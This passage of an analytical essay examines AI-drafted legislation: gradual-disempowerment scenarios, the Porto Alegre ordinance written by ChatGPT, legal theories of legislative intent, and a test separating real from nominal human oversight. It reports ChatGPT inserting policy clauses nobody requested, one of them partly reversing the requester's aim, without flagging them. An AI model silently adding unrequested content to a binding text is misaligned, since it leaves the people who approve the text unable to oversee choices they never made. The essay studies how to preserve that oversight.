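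Another criticism is that the theory leaves out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse, as though society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

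Legislatures provide some evidence that the outcome isn't fixed. The House has hired more attorneys, Senator Slotkin restricts what her staff may do with AI, and Maggy Krell wants to amend California's constitution. But Jedlička doesn't assume resistance will go smoothly. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

### Losing the ability to object

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) offers a more specific version of the theory, set around 2049, after AI has matched human abilities. "Policy myopia" means attending to visible crises while neglecting slower, more serious problems.

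In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention make visible crises seem even more urgent. Governments move their experts onto these crises, and the people who understood the slower problems leave or lose the skill. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so institutions skip it more often, which leaves even fewer people able to question what the AI recommends. Meanwhile, the systems keep applying the values people gave them decades earlier. Elected representatives still vote, but they ratify recommendations they can't assess.

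The part about lost expertise best fits Congress today, where urgent work already leaves the House attorneys too little time for teaching. The part about outdated values fits less well because a later Congress can amend a statute, although it needs somebody who understands the old statute to do so safely.

Sahoo also simulated the process, and human capacity fell past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as ways for people to contest decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from observing any government, so they are not a forecast for Congress. Capacity can also grow, as hiring in the House counsel's office shows.

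One of Sahoo's remedies makes sense whether or not the simulation is right. He would require people to deliberate over some important decisions themselves, even if AI could do it faster, because they lose the ability if they never use it. A congressional office could easily do this by having each new aide work through a few bills with an attorney before using a chatbot to draft one.

### The Porto Alegre ordinance

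In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had drafted it. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had used a one-sentence prompt to request a bill that would stop the water authority from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. According to *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, ChatGPT took 15 seconds to write a bill that would normally have taken his six-person team several days.

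ChatGPT produced eight articles, including policies Rosário hadn't asked for. Under one, if the authority took more than 30 days to replace a stolen meter, the owner would not have to pay for water used while it was missing. "Who knows where she got the 30-day thing from!" said Rosário, who calls the chatbot "she". He liked the idea and kept it. ChatGPT also added an exception that let the authority charge owners whose negligence had led to the theft, which undid part of what he had asked for. It is unclear whether any councillor gave this exception much thought.

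Rosário revealed the origin of the text only after the mayor had signed it in November. According to an Associated Press report in The Independent, he had presented it to his 35 colleagues without making any changes. Rosário may not have changed it himself, but the council's staff did.

A record from Porto Alegre City Council shows ChatGPT's draft alongside the version produced by the council's legislative drafting section. The section noticed that the written justification stopped midway because ChatGPT had reached its length limit. Rosário's office, which had missed this, asked ChatGPT for a shorter one. The section then turned the bill into an amendment to a 1987 law on water services and deleted an article that let the authority issue further rules. It also replaced "property owner" with "user of the service", the wording enacted in Porto Alegre City Council's *Lei Complementar nº 993*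 (2023). Under ChatGPT's wording, the authority could arguably have kept charging a tenant who paid the water bill.

The council's legal office also gave an opinion, and the bill went to the Constitution and Justice Committee, according to the committee's report, Porto Alegre City Council's *Parecer CCJ*. Several people whose job was to examine bills had therefore checked the AI-written text before it became law, and it was short enough for any councillor to read in a few minutes.

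The case does show that legislators can't tell when a chatbot has written a bill, and that a chatbot's policy idea can become law because one person likes it. Nobody in the process knew how long it takes to replace a water meter. Rosário said he had asked the water authority for help and got no reply. Without ChatGPT, one of his assistants would have had to find out how the authority worked, but ChatGPT supplied a plausible number of days, so the office didn't need to ask again.

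Rosário's colleagues felt that he had deceived them, and one called for the council to revoke the law. Hamilton Sossmeier, the council's president, called it a "dangerous precedent" and worried that more complex laws might follow, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). Rosário replied that councillors often copy the wording of other cities' laws, and that ChatGPT does much the same. That is a good defence of the method, but a councillor who copies another city's 30-day limit can ask that city whether it works.

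### What a vote on an unread bill enacts

The ordinance became law even though the councillors were wrong about who wrote it. Lawyers already had to explain how people can make law by voting for words they haven't read. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz answered that legislators need only intend the text in front of them to become law, with whatever meaning such a text normally has. A member who votes for the rural doctors' bill without reading it can intend that, whether an attorney or a chatbot drafted it.

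Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, separate three kinds of intention that this answer combines. A legislator can intend to make a law, to make one with particular content, or to change how people behave. In the usual process, the member intends to pass a law and to bring more doctors to rural areas, and the attorney chooses the words. When a chatbot drafts the bill from a short prompt, the member still has both aims, but nobody has chosen the words.

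Rabanos and Spaić conclude that the text can still be law. They draw partly on Karl Olivecrona, a Swedish legal philosopher who thought that a rule works independently of anyone's will once it has been labelled as law through the right formalities. They also discuss Francesca Poggi's view that legislators share an intention to take part in a procedure and accept its result. On either view, a text is law because of how people adopt and use it.

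Rabanos and Spaić illustrate this with a tribe that finds a book of rules, reads it, holds a meeting and decides to live by it. A member of the tribe later discovers that a thousand cats walking on typewriters produced the sentences, and that someone with no intention of making law collected the ones that made sense. Rabanos and Spaić think the rules are still law.

That seems right, but the tribe had read the book. Its law had no author in the usual sense, while an AI-drafted bill that nobody studies has neither an author nor readers. The story therefore shows that a community can do without an author, but not that a legislature can do without anyone who knows what it is enacting.

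By reading a bill, a legislator can also supply some of the missing intention. Rosário didn't invent the 30-day limit, but he noticed it, liked it and kept it, so it is reasonable to call it his choice. The same can't be said of a clause that no one noticed. Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold's 2023 bill on AI, which he drafted with ChatGPT's help, declared that any errors belonged to its human authors. Such a declaration settles who takes the blame for a clause that nobody chose, but it can't supply a reason for the clause.

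Many legal scholars would reply that Congress never had intentions of this kind. Manning's *Inside Congress's Mind* notes that rival schools of interpretation largely agree on this. A body with hundreds of members rarely has a shared view on the hard questions that reach the courts. Textualists therefore ask how a reasonable person would read the words. One older school presumes that legislators were "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably", which is a rule for judges rather than a description of what anyone was thinking. Judges can apply either method to a clause written by a chatbot.

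If legislative intent was always a fiction, AI authorship doesn't make a statute any less valid, but it does weaken some of judges' reasons for reading statutes as they do. Textualists keep closely to the wording partly because it may record a compromise. A judge who follows the word "primarily" upholds a bargain if two committee members settled on it after an argument, but not if a chatbot supplied it and nobody noticed.

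Judges who consult committee reports face a similar problem. According to Manning, the law professor Peter Strauss defends this practice because it shows respect for how legislators analysed the problem, even though the reports can't reveal what Congress intended. A report that a chatbot wrote and nobody checked contains no analysis by a legislator or an aide. Judges will seldom know which reports those are, so they will probably keep treating all reports alike.

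### When approval is nominal

A law can be valid even if nobody who approved it could have changed it. The British monarch approves every Act of Parliament, and no monarch has refused since Queen Anne in 1708. Few people mind, because the decision now rests with an elected Parliament. If AI made the legislature's vote a formality, the decision could move to party leaders, junior aides or the companies that train the models. If a chatbot added a definition by accident, nobody would have decided to include it.

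*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human influence as the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements for using AI. It warns that people could lose this influence while keeping their formal authority. For a member voting on one bill, oversight can be called real if the following five conditions hold, and nominal if any of them clearly fails:

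- Information: the member can find out what the bill does, including anything its summary leaves out.
- Competence: the member, or somebody the member has good reason to trust, can tell a right answer from a wrong one.
- Time: they can do this before the vote.
- Power: the member has a realistic way to change the text or help defeat it.
- Reason: the member has enough to gain from using that power, or little enough to lose.

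Staff can supply the information and the competence. Hardly any member could work out the Medicare formula alone, so every Congress in living memory would fail a test that required personal expertise. But each condition matters. Marjorie Taylor Greene says she lacked information about the ban on state AI laws. The House members who objected to the phone-records clause in November 2025 had the information, but most were unwilling to prolong a government shutdown over it.

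The table applies the test to an ordinary member who did not sponsor the bill. The entries are judgements based on how each process usually works.

| Set-up | Information | Competence | Time | Power | Reason | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts lead the drafting | Through staff | Through staff | Usually enough | Yes, mostly in committee | Sometimes | Real |
| Rushed spending bill, with staff | Patchy | Through staff | Too little | Very little | Rarely | Nominal |
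| AI drafts, counsel check | Through staff | Through counsel | Enough if counsel aren't overloaded | Yes, mostly in committee | Sometimes | Real while counsel keep up |
| AI drafts, legislature without staff | From AI, colleagues or lobbyists | On familiar subjects | Often too little | Yes | Sometimes | Nominal on complex bills |
| AI drafts, only AI checks | From AI | Not yet shown | Enough | Yes | Only if the AI objects | Nominal for now |

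When experts lead the drafting, a member who wonders about the rural rate can ask an aide, who can ask the attorney. The weakest part of this process is the member's motivation, since few voters reward a member for correcting a formula. But staff fix most such errors even if the member doesn't care about them. Members outside the committee have less influence over the text, but they can still get an explanation and vote no.

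A rushed spending bill fails the test even without AI, because members have too little time to study it and little chance of changing it. Congress neutralised the tax-return clause of 2004, so a nominal process can still catch something. But that clause was scandalous enough to stop a bill that leaders were desperate to pass. An accidental cut to doctors' pay would probably have gone through. Rushed spending bills are the best evidence for the continuity argument.

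AI drafting checked by counsel does almost as well as expert drafting, because the attorney still knows the law and can ask the aide what the member wants. But this check can weaken even if the procedure stays the same. An attorney with ten chatbot drafts due the next morning may correct the citations and never ask about households that owe no tax. The Porto Alegre ordinance counts as checked AI drafting. The councillors didn't know that AI had drafted it, but the text was short, staff had revised it, and the council was free to reject it.

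In a legislature without staff, how well members can judge an AI-drafted bill depends largely on its subject. A legislator who farms may be a better judge of a chatbot's irrigation bill than of its bill on hospital payments. A member of a small chamber may also find it easier to get a bill changed than one of 435 House members would. AI might leave these legislators' oversight nominal but still give them more information than they had when they relied on lobbyists' drafts. Where a nonpartisan office reworks the drafts, the legislature is more like the House, which has its own counsel.

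The hardest case is a bill that AI drafts and only AI checks. The models have plenty of time, and a good one may explain the Medicare formula better than most aides. Members already trust attorneys whose work they can't check, so it is fair to ask why they shouldn't trust a model the same way.

Members have reasons to trust the attorney, who has a record on earlier bills, colleagues who might notice a mistake, and a job to lose. They could come to trust a model on its record too. If several models matched experienced counsel at finding flaws planted in old bills, and didn't all miss the same ones, it would be hard to insist that only a person can supply the competence. Nobody seems to have published such a result, which is why the table includes the words "for now".

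Even a model that passed could not settle every choice in a bill, because some are questions of policy. No test can establish whether a household that owes no tax should get $2,000 towards the cost of seeing a doctor. If one model drafted a tax credit that excluded that household, and another confirmed that the credit was consistent with existing law, the member would be approving a policy that no person had chosen. The member could ask the model which choices it had made and then decide on them, but someone would have to think to ask.
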